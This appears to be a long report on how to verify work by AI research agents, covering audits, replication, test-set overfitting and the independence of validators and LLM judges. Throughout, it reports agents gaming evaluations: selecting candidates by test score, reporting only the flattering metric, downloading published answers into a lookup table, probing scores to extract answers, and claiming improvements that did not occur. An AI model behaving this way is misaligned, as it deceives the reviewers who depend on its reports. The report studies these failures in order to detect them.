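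The third pitfall was reporting only the more flattering of two metrics. One metric gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours, and false labels lowered one or the other. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When they listed the colour metric first, it usually reported both. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to flatter the result. *The AI Scientist-v2* reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

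The most serious finding concerned post-hoc selection, or choosing what to report after seeing how it did on the test. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every score, and then reversed only their test scores. A system that selects on training and search-set scores should make the same choice either way. With the original scores, *The AI Scientist-v2* picked the best candidate in 82 percent of 200 trials and never picked the worst. After the reversal, it picked the originally top-ranked candidate in 31.5 percent of trials and the originally bottom-ranked one in 49 percent. Agent Laboratory picked the originally top-ranked candidate less often after the reversal, down from 78.5 to 43.5 percent, and the bottom-ranked one more often, up from 1 to 10 percent.

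So both systems were using the test set to choose among candidates. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates their reported scores, because Luo and colleagues created the conflict between the scores. With five equally good candidates at 80 percent accuracy, luck would raise the winner's score by only about half a point on a test of 10,000 cases, but by nearly five points on a test of 100. A reader of the paper could not tell that the selection had happened.

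NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the developers of the two systems did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said they were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems already carry warnings about human oversight. NDTV also reports Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint is more cautious, describing undisclosed data substitutions and reporting no evidence of deliberate metric misuse.

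### What a reviewer needs to see

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the missing records matter. For each pitfall they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and planted the flaw by hand where it was rare or absent. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each project for the pitfall. The table shows how often it was right.

| Pitfall | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
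|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from the same group, which are 53.7 percent with the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with the other records. The auditor was a program, so human experts might do better or worse in either case. But even experts can't find an undisclosed substitution in a text that contains no trace of it.

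Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed 22 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, about four out of five of the projects it flagged would be sound. Experts can use such an audit to decide where to look, but it can't replace their judgment.

Other audits found faults that are obvious once someone runs the code. *ScientistOne* (2026), which examined 75 agent-written papers, describes one whose text would give a reviewer no reason for suspicion, but whose code crashed the official scoring program. Another paper's score of 0.697 was reproducible, but its code got that score by rearranging the columns of a table in a way the scoring program did not detect. To find this, someone had to read the code and know what the benchmark was for. A third paper's code contained none of the methods the paper described.

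The problem also occurs in research done by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that an expert praised an AI reviewer that had read the code behind a neuroscience paper. The manuscript claimed 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation, a way of testing a model on different parts of the data, but the code ran 68 fixed rounds.

Scores also tend to drop when the records are open. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that papers by three coding agents scored between 0.42 and 0.86 points lower in a review that covered the code and results. The faults included numbers that didn't match the logs and components that existed only in the text. The developers of one such system admit in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) that a reviewer of the text could not tell even if every ablation were invented. (An ablation removes one part of a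 method to see what that part contributes.)

Newer models do better, but their papers still need expert review. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a preprint of October 2026 in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on questions from scientists. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114, such as reports of experiments that never took place. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. The other six agents never passed.

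A reviewer of an agent's work therefore needs considerably more than a manuscript:

- The question and instructions as they stood before the run, to show whether the agent answered something else. Shin's log revealed this kind of drift in the forecasting study.
- A record of every attempt, including the discarded ones, with the scores the agent saw and when it saw them. This is the only place where post-hoc selection is visible.
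- The code, the scoring program and the exact data splits, so that the reviewer can look for leakage and substituted data.
- The raw outputs behind each reported number.
- The software versions, random seeds and computing budget, without which an outsider can't repeat the run.

The program that runs the experiments should write this record, and the agent should have no way to edit it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't catch misconduct that never appears in the logs.

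### Letting outsiders repeat the work

The same records make replication possible, and agents have made it much easier to attempt. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face hosted a 19-day event in which volunteers used coding agents to try to replicate papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They published a logbook of each attempt, and an automated judge checked the logbooks.

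According to Plushcap's summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The organizers had 35,908 claims from those papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. In 23 percent, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

The other 88 percent may still be sound. Many attempts were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what was needed or because the volunteers could test only a small version. The organizers offered early participants 20 dollars each in computing credit, which buys little computing for machine learning (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and further review disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

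Some of the faults were real, though, including an error in a theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function (the quantity a model learns to reduce) in a paper and the one in its code. In other cases, counterexamples appeared only past the point where short experiments had stopped. Several authors confirmed findings and began corrections. The conclusion of Abid's project is that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and to interpret behaviour over long runs.

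A smaller study by SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, spent more on each paper. It used agents to check all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the same conference, the top 0.7 percent of submissions. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports 105 completed reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40 percent of a paper's claims and eight confirmed more than 80 percent. Qazinform gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80 percent of its claims confirmed.

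Huxiu reports that the median cost of fully reproducing a paper is about 8,900 dollars, with 17 papers above 100,000 dollars. It also reports that some attempts failed because files were missing, dependencies were broken or public models had gone offline.

Rerunning the original code is the weakest form of replication, because it confirms only that the reported numbers came from that code and those data. A group that collects new data tests whether the result holds beyond the original sample. Most of what agents did at ICML can't replace this kind of replication, especially in fields where new data come from a laboratory or clinic.

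### Scarce, divided and persuadable experts

Agents can produce far more work than the available experts can review. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed a specialist and days of reviewing. Conference reviewing is already under strain. ICML received almost 24,000 submissions in 2026 and relies partly on reciprocal reviewers, who review other papers in return for submitting their own. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 of these reviewers broke the rules on using language models and that the chairs rejected 497 papers as a result.

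Random sampling can make limited expert time go further. Suppose that experts closely examine one result in ten, chosen after submission so that nobody can predict which. A laboratory that submits 20 flawed results then has an 88 percent chance of having at least one of them examined. This discourages carelessness but offers no assurance about the results that nobody examined. A claim that others will build on should get a full review whether or not it is sampled.

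Sampling also helps when logs are too long to read in full. If one run in ten has a problem, a reviewer who reads 30 runs at random has about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one run in a thousand does, the chance is 3 percent. The reviewer should therefore also check each decision that could invalidate the whole result by itself, such as how the agent split the data and how it chose the final version.

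Programs can find more places for experts to look. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 87 papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies, each with the relevant lines. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged only two to be wrong and another ten trivial. Checking such reports is a good use of an expert's time, but this check measured how often the reported discrepancies were real, not how many the agent missed.

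Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. If those subjective differences are independent, they account for a quarter of the variation when three reviewers' scores are averaged and a seventh when six are. Adding reviewers won't help with errors that all of them tend to miss.

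A better remedy for much of this disagreement is to ask narrower questions. Two reviewers may differ on whether a paper deserves a 3 or a 4, but they should agree on whether the test data influenced the choice of model. The Kosmos evaluators judged individual statements this way. In the Carnegie Mellon study, scientists fixed their questions and standards before they saw any papers, so they could not settle for an easier goal after reading a polished manuscript. None of the 135 papers met every standard, not even those that had passed the integrity review. But a fixed list covers only the faults someone thought of, and experts are valuable largely because they notice others, so the review form should leave room for those.

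Most of the available evidence on fluent writing concerns AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites experiments in which AI reviewers changed their scores when a paper was reworded without changing its content, and accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the cheat. Human experts may or may not be harder to fool. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' writing worked against them, since both reviewers complained that it was dense and hard to follow.

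As a precaution, reviewers can start with only the question, methods and results, and write down what these show before reading the agent's conclusions. Organizers can also slip in a few papers with planted faults, as Luo and colleagues did for their auditor, and measure how many the reviewers catch.

Hiding from reviewers whether a human or an agent wrote a paper addresses a different bias, for or against work by machines. This is hard to combine with a shadow evaluation, because the original authors recognize their own question. Another specialist could compare the agent's paper with the human one without knowing which is which. Logs would reveal which paper is the agent's, so this reviewer should judge the importance and reasoning first, and someone else should audit the records.

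None of these measures helps if the same expert comments on draft after draft, because the agent can learn what satisfies that person, just as it can with a test set. The final review should therefore go to someone who has not advised the agent.

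## Does repeated use of one test set really mislead agents?

Researchers agree that adaptive reuse can ruin a test. Blum and Hardt pushed a leaderboard score well above 50 percent using only random guesses. But people who want a working model don't submit a thousand random guesses and take a vote, and tests that researchers have reused for years have often stayed informative. Researchers disagree about whether an agent in a research loop behaves more like these people or more like Blum and Hardt's attack.

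### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The usual evidence that reuse does little harm comes from two 2019 studies of human research. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to make new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs. According to Bertran, Roth and Wu's summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, models were noticeably less accurate on the new photographs, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old photographs, the later improvements should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. A slightly harder test set would lower every model's score but leave the improvements in place.

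Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked at more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check a public leaderboard throughout, but a separate test set decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also review several explanations. Mania and colleagues argued that the models people submit tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand entries may amount to only a few distinct ones. Feldman and colleagues showed that a test is harder to exploit when each case has many possible labels.

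Research agents resemble automatic tuning programs at least as much as they resemble people, and the evidence on automatic tuning is less reassuring. In a large reanalysis that Bertran, Roth and Wu cite, Schneider and colleagues found that searches for good model settings often overfit to the validation data. The effect was usually mild, but sometimes a search chose settings that performed worse than the ones it started with.

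### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu propose another explanation, which they tested on agents. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the strategy they end up with is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a training schedule. A short list can hold little information about the test. Writing down the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no cases takes 5,000 bits. A message of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 530 bits, some of which must describe the model.

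People can't forget what they have seen of a test, but an experimenter can start a fresh agent with no memory of the search. The experiment used this to put a bottleneck between the search and the final model:

1. An explorer agent repeatedly changes a training script, for up to several hundred rounds, and sees each version's score on the search set.
2. For every new best score, a second agent reads the explorer's records and writes a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens.
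3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only the summary and the training data, and trains a model. It never sees the search set, the explorer's code or any score.
4. The researchers compare the two models' scores on the search set.

All the agents ran on Claude Opus. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, recognizing images and training a language model. The search sets held 5,000 to 50,000 cases, except in the language-modelling task, which used 5 million tokens of text.

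The explorers recorded 41 new best scores. For 38 of them, the reproducer came within 5 percent of the explorer's score or beat it, whether the summary was limited to 32 or 64 tokens. The other three were on image-recognition tasks. Reproducers given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the summaries conveyed the later improvements. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Performance held up with a 16-token summary but dropped sharply with an 8-token one, which had no room for details such as the batch size.

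On all eight tasks, explorers that were told only whether each model beat the best so far did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Most of the useful changes were apparently large enough that the explorers didn't need exact scores.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also calculated 95 percent intervals for the five classification tasks, with margins of error from 0.6 to 2.5 points. These margins were smaller than the 2.4 to 4.7 points that the general formula gives for 5,000 cases, because most of the test sets were larger and pass/fail scores allow a formula that gives smaller margins. The gaps between search and held-out scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins.

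This is good evidence against gross overfitting, but the comparison with the reproducers was too coarse to detect the winner's curse. If an explorer scores 94 percent, a reproducer counts as matching it with any score above about 89.5 percent. On 5,000 cases, the top scorer among 100 equally good candidates would look only about 0.8 points better than it is. A short summary can also include a choice that scored well by luck. Seed 137 from the autoresearch run takes a token or two to write down, and identifying the best of 100 candidates takes seven bits.

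The formal guarantee for the summaries is also weak. With 32 tokens, the same vocabulary and 5,000 cases, it allows an error of about 20 points because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that this bound is loose and covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Short strategies may help explain why these searches overfitted so little, but the large test sets could explain just as much.

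The agents may also have learned some of the public test data during training, and neither bottleneck would block that knowledge. One of the eight datasets avoids this problem because it is synthetic, and the reproducers matched the explorer every time on it.

### When the agents could read the answers

If a gain depends on particular test cases, it should disappear when a reproducer has only a short summary to work from. Bertran, Roth and Wu checked this by making the agents overfit. The researchers gave the explorers the search cases with the answers and told them that their only goal was to maximize the score. For some tasks, they also shrank the search set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the search data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the search score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out score.

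This time the summaries could be up to 128 tokens long. The reproducers fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce identified every overfitted result with a false positive rate of 9 percent.

That makes it a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove overfitting. If one result in 20 were overfitted, nearly two-thirds of the flagged results would be false alarms. The experiment also covered only blatant cases. A 10 percent gap at a score of 94 is about 8.5 points, so an exploit worth two points could go unnoticed.

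Every run combined the aggressive instruction with full access to the answers, so the experiment can't show the effect of the instruction alone. Testing a determined agent that sees only scores would be more realistic.

### Noise or memorization in Kaggle competitions

Agents that enter old Kaggle competitions gave a stronger reason to worry. In 2025 Toledo and colleagues, who built an agent called AIRA-dojo, found that submitting each run's attempt with the best test score, instead of the one with the best validation score, would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Performance also declined in long runs, which they attributed to overfitting.

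The 9 to 13 points probably overstate the harm, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test and would win a few extra medals even without overfitting.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIRA2* that the real problem was noisy scoring. In the earlier systems, the agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. Candidates could be scored on different data, so a mediocre one could win because its cases were easy. Some evaluation code had bugs that produced a perfect score regardless of the data.

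Their new agent, built at Meta, used a fixed split of the labelled data: 80 percent for training, 10 percent as the search set, and 10 percent only for choosing the final entry. A separate program did the scoring, and the agent saw scores but no answers from either of the smaller sets.

The table shows the average result on 30 competitions with each kind of scoring. Results are percentile ranks on the human leaderboards, where 100 means first place.

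| Running time | Agent scores itself | Fixed split, outside scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

In the table, the differences are 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, although the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that performance with self-scoring peaked early and then declined. However, the drop after 24 hours was half a point, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the table is better evidence of a stall than of a decline.

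The next step tested for memorization. When the final entry was chosen by its search score, test results kept improving as the run went on. If the agent had overfitted to the search set, they should have gotten worse. Choosing by the untouched 10 percent instead made only a "marginal" difference, for which Hambardzumyan and colleagues give no figure. Even choosing by the test scores would have gained only about 4 percentile points.

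This is convincing evidence that the agent did not memorize its search set. The evidence that noise caused the earlier trouble is weaker, because the new protocol fixed the split and, at the same time, removed the agent's faulty scoring code and any chance to game a score it reported itself.

The explanation is plausible, though. Much of the sampling noise cancels when all candidates are tested on the same cases, so reusing one fixed test can rank them better than giving each a different test of the same size. Part of the dispute is also about what "overfitting" means, since lucky splits produce a winner's curse, which counts as overfitting in the broad sense.

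Hambardzumyan and colleagues also caution that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power. They add that the language model's training data may have included winning Kaggle solutions, and that a longer search gives the model more chances to recall one.

Hiding the answers did not protect another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, which has 20 machine-learning tasks. The same system beat the best recorded result on 11 of them, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found integrity problems in five. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the published answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100 percent, while the previous best was 78. On another task, all three record-beating runs had trained on public data that was the test set.

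### Did the methods of Anthropic's agents transfer?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that could use a test as often as they liked. The agents had to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a set of chat data and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

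Wen and colleagues say their test set was essentially a validation set, because the agents received a score for every submission. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next one. Agents also extracted answers by changing the prediction for one case and checking whether the score rose. A cap on submissions suppressed these tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of search.

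The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

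A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the most effective one, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect the signal they drew from the model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method can't work at that scale.

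Wen and colleagues report that some high-scoring tricks also passed tests on harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns the tricks relied on. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, an agent worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually right. The researchers recommend using entirely new datasets for the final check.

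Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader target. The agents looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each fault, they optimized three to five benchmarks at once. The total score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if results on any benchmark failed to improve. The agents never saw the test cases or learned which further benchmark the researchers had held out.

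The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks used in the search. On the held-out benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. A method could lose most of its gain and still pass that test, so the result shows that the gains were real but doesn't show that they were as large as on the search benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues next used the held-out benchmark to choose methods for further tests. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations run by an automated auditing program called Petri, the methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The Petri results are more independent evidence because they were not used to choose the methods.

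Agents that optimized only one benchmark did not find a method that generalized. The blog post *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* reports this result for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for, but 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and −11.9 percent on a third, where it was worse than no training. The method had adapted to the style of the first benchmark without seeing any of its test cases.

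Luck played a smaller part. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its fault, and its method was already effective. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is still biased upwards.

### Why the results differ

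Test size accounts for much of the disagreement. Hu and Tang's loops overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points on 16 reused items. Sampling noise is about 18 times smaller on 5,000 items, which would reduce the overstatement to about one point. That fits the gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points that Bertran, Roth and Wu measured on tests of at least 5,000 items. Ning and colleagues' agents also searched on small molecular sets, where they found gains that later vanished.

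The number of trials matters less when the agent learns little from each. Several hundred trials did no visible damage in the explorers' ordinary runs. But an agent that changes one prediction at a time can learn one answer per submission from exact scores. It can do the same with yes-or-no feedback if even the smallest improvement counts. Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, would hide the effect of changing a single prediction.

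A large test offers no protection if the agent can obtain the answers, as it did on FinQA, or if a candidate can exploit features that all the test cases share. Gallego's kernels, for example, relied on the measured configurations, and 30 percent of the apparent wins failed on others.

Reusing a test set can also mislead people about the steps of a search without spoiling its result, as happened with the false promotions in Sun and colleagues' forest experiment.

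Overfitting is probably a minor problem for an agent that sees only scores on several thousand cases. The greater danger is that the test doesn't represent the task. Overfitting becomes a serious problem when the test has only a few dozen cases or the agent can see the answers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies fully separates luck in picking the best candidate from the effect of adaptive reuse. To separate them with a replay, a researcher could save every candidate from an ordinary run and measure how far the winner's search score exceeds its accuracy on a very large held-out set. The researcher would then score all the saved candidates on a fresh set of the same size as the search set, pick the winner there and measure its excess in the same way.

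The fresh set had no influence on the candidates, so the second excess comes from luck alone. If the first excess is larger on average over many runs, adaptive reuse explains the difference. If that difference varies by about two points from run to run, 32 runs would be enough to detect an average difference of one point about 80% of the time. Repeating the replay with 50, 500 and 5,000 cases would show how many cases are needed before the effect stops mattering.

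Settling the Kaggle dispute requires a different comparison, between four versions of the same agent. The versions differ in whether the agent or an outside program does the scoring, and in whether the split stays fixed or changes with each candidate. If noise caused the earlier decline, fixing the split should prevent it even when the agent does its own scoring. If bugs or gaming caused it, outside scoring should prevent it even when the split keeps changing.

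Neither experiment would detect a method that suits only one benchmark's style. The final versions should therefore also be tested on a second benchmark that other people built, preferably from data collected after the language model's training ended.

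## What makes a validator independent enough?

A benchmark built by other people is separate from the research loop in who made it, but the agent's language model may have seen it in training, and its scoring program may sit in a folder the agent can edit. Calling a validator "independent" is therefore too imprecise. It is more useful to list what the validator and the loop could share and check each item separately.

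### Six things a validator can share with the loop

| What they may share | How a false result gets through | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The test contains near-copies of the training cases | Search for overlap before the run |
| Information about earlier attempts | The agent has seen past verdicts, or the validator has read the agent's own account of its success | List every file and message that each could read |
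| Method | Both analyses rest on the same wrong assumption | Run both on a case where the assumption is false |
| Underlying model | The judge and the agent run on the same language model and overlook the same mistakes | Count the planted errors that both miss |
| Control of code and records | The agent can edit the scoring program or the log | Try to change them from the agent's account |
| Interests | The team that needs the result picks the validator and can ignore it | Find out who can overrule it and who pays for it |

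A validator can pass five of these checks and fail the sixth. A-Lab's X-ray instrument was a separate device, but if the lab's critics are right, the software that interpreted its patterns relied on the same assumption as the predictions. A proof checker, by contrast, shares almost nothing with the model that wrote the proof.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating software, distinguishes three kinds of independence, and NASA uses the same three for its critical software. Technical independence means the people who check the software took no part in developing it and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organization decides what to examine and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the budget for the checking, so they can't stop it by cutting its funding.

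Managerial and financial independence correspond to the last row of the table, and technical independence covers much of the rest. But the standard was written for teams of people, who rarely submit hundreds of versions in a night. None of the three kinds of independence directly addresses feedback from earlier attempts, or a checker that runs on the same language model as the author. A research group could satisfy all three by hiring an outside firm that then uses the model that wrote the paper to review it.

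Small groups can rarely afford an outside firm, but they can get some of the benefit by having a colleague with no stake in the paper keep the held-out data and report the score, whatever it is.

A researcher can inspect data overlap, file access and budgets before a run starts. Shared assumptions and blind spots are harder to find because they show only in the errors that two validators share.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

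Take two validators that each miss 20 percent of false results. If their misses are independent, both miss the same false result 4 percent of the time. If $p$ is the miss rate of each and $r$ the correlation between their misses, the joint rate is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $r = 0.5$, this gives $0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$. Out of 100 false results, 12 get past both validators instead of four. When the first validator misses an error, the second also misses it 60 percent of the time.

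Validators can have correlated misses without influencing each other. Suppose a quarter of all false results are subtle, and each validator misses 65 percent of the subtle ones and 5 percent of the others. Each then misses 20 percent overall, and nearly 11 percent of false results are missed by both because the same results are hard for both.

A similar formula applies to averaging scores. If $m$ equally noisy scorers have errors with a correlation of $r$ between any two, their average is as precise as that of

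$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent scorers. Five scorers with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the value can never exceed $1/r$, or about 1.7 in this case. Replacing one of the five with a scorer that makes different mistakes does more good than adding ten of the same kind.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the output most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about three runs per million.

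Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

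Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, based on their individual failure rates. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees counts too. Programs from different universities shared such faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that unusual mistakes are easier to catch in testing,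 which leaves the common ones behind.

The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Imperfect independence can still be useful. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right on every input, because no more than eight were ever wrong on the same one.

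Writing 27 versions of a program used to be far too expensive. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it cheap and that people are experimenting with the approach again. But 27 programs from one model may be much more alike than programs written by 27 students.

### When language models judge each other

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options for each question would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly longer lists of options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

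Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models pick the same plausible wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, all the good models will make the same "error". That could partly explain why accurate models seem so alike. The cause matters less in a research loop, because a plausible mistake in an experiment can mislead the agent and the judge in the same way.

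Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. Each judge marked another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that both models gave, and underrated stronger ones.

LLM judges tend to favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. A common remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked answers by 39 models without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for each model's real accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice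 version of the same questions, with 51 percent right against 41 percent for the small Qwen model.

Newer studies have applied the formula for correlated scorers to panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

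A different model still seems better than a second copy of the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the faults that models reported when reviewing the same material. Two sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37 to 46 percent. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference. The study treats these numbers as descriptive, because a model that simply reports more faults will also overlap less. The numbers also don't measure how often two reviewers miss the same fault, which is what matters for a gate.

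*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a setup closer to what a gate does. On all seven benchmarks, several models from different families choosing among candidate answers by consensus did better than a single model judging its own candidates. But the comparison changes both the number of judges and their family, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using different families.

### One agent, three evaluators

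A separate and stronger judge can still fail if it can't see the evidence. In July 2026, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, reported an experiment that kept the agent and its task the same and changed only the evaluator. The agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app to persuade more simulated users to sign up. A hidden simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features, including the size of the page and the number of steps. There were three evaluators:

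- Self-report accepted every change that the agent made and described as an improvement.
- The judge was a stronger language model that read the full files, the latest edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could bloat the page.
- Outside measurement accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six changes, and the loop undid every change that the evaluator rejected. The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 30 of the changes brought no gain or made things worse. Sign-ups started at an average of 33.

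| Evaluator | Accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 95 | 77 |
| Judge | 9 | 4 | 100 | 87 |
| Outside measurement | 8 | 0 | 113 | 113 |

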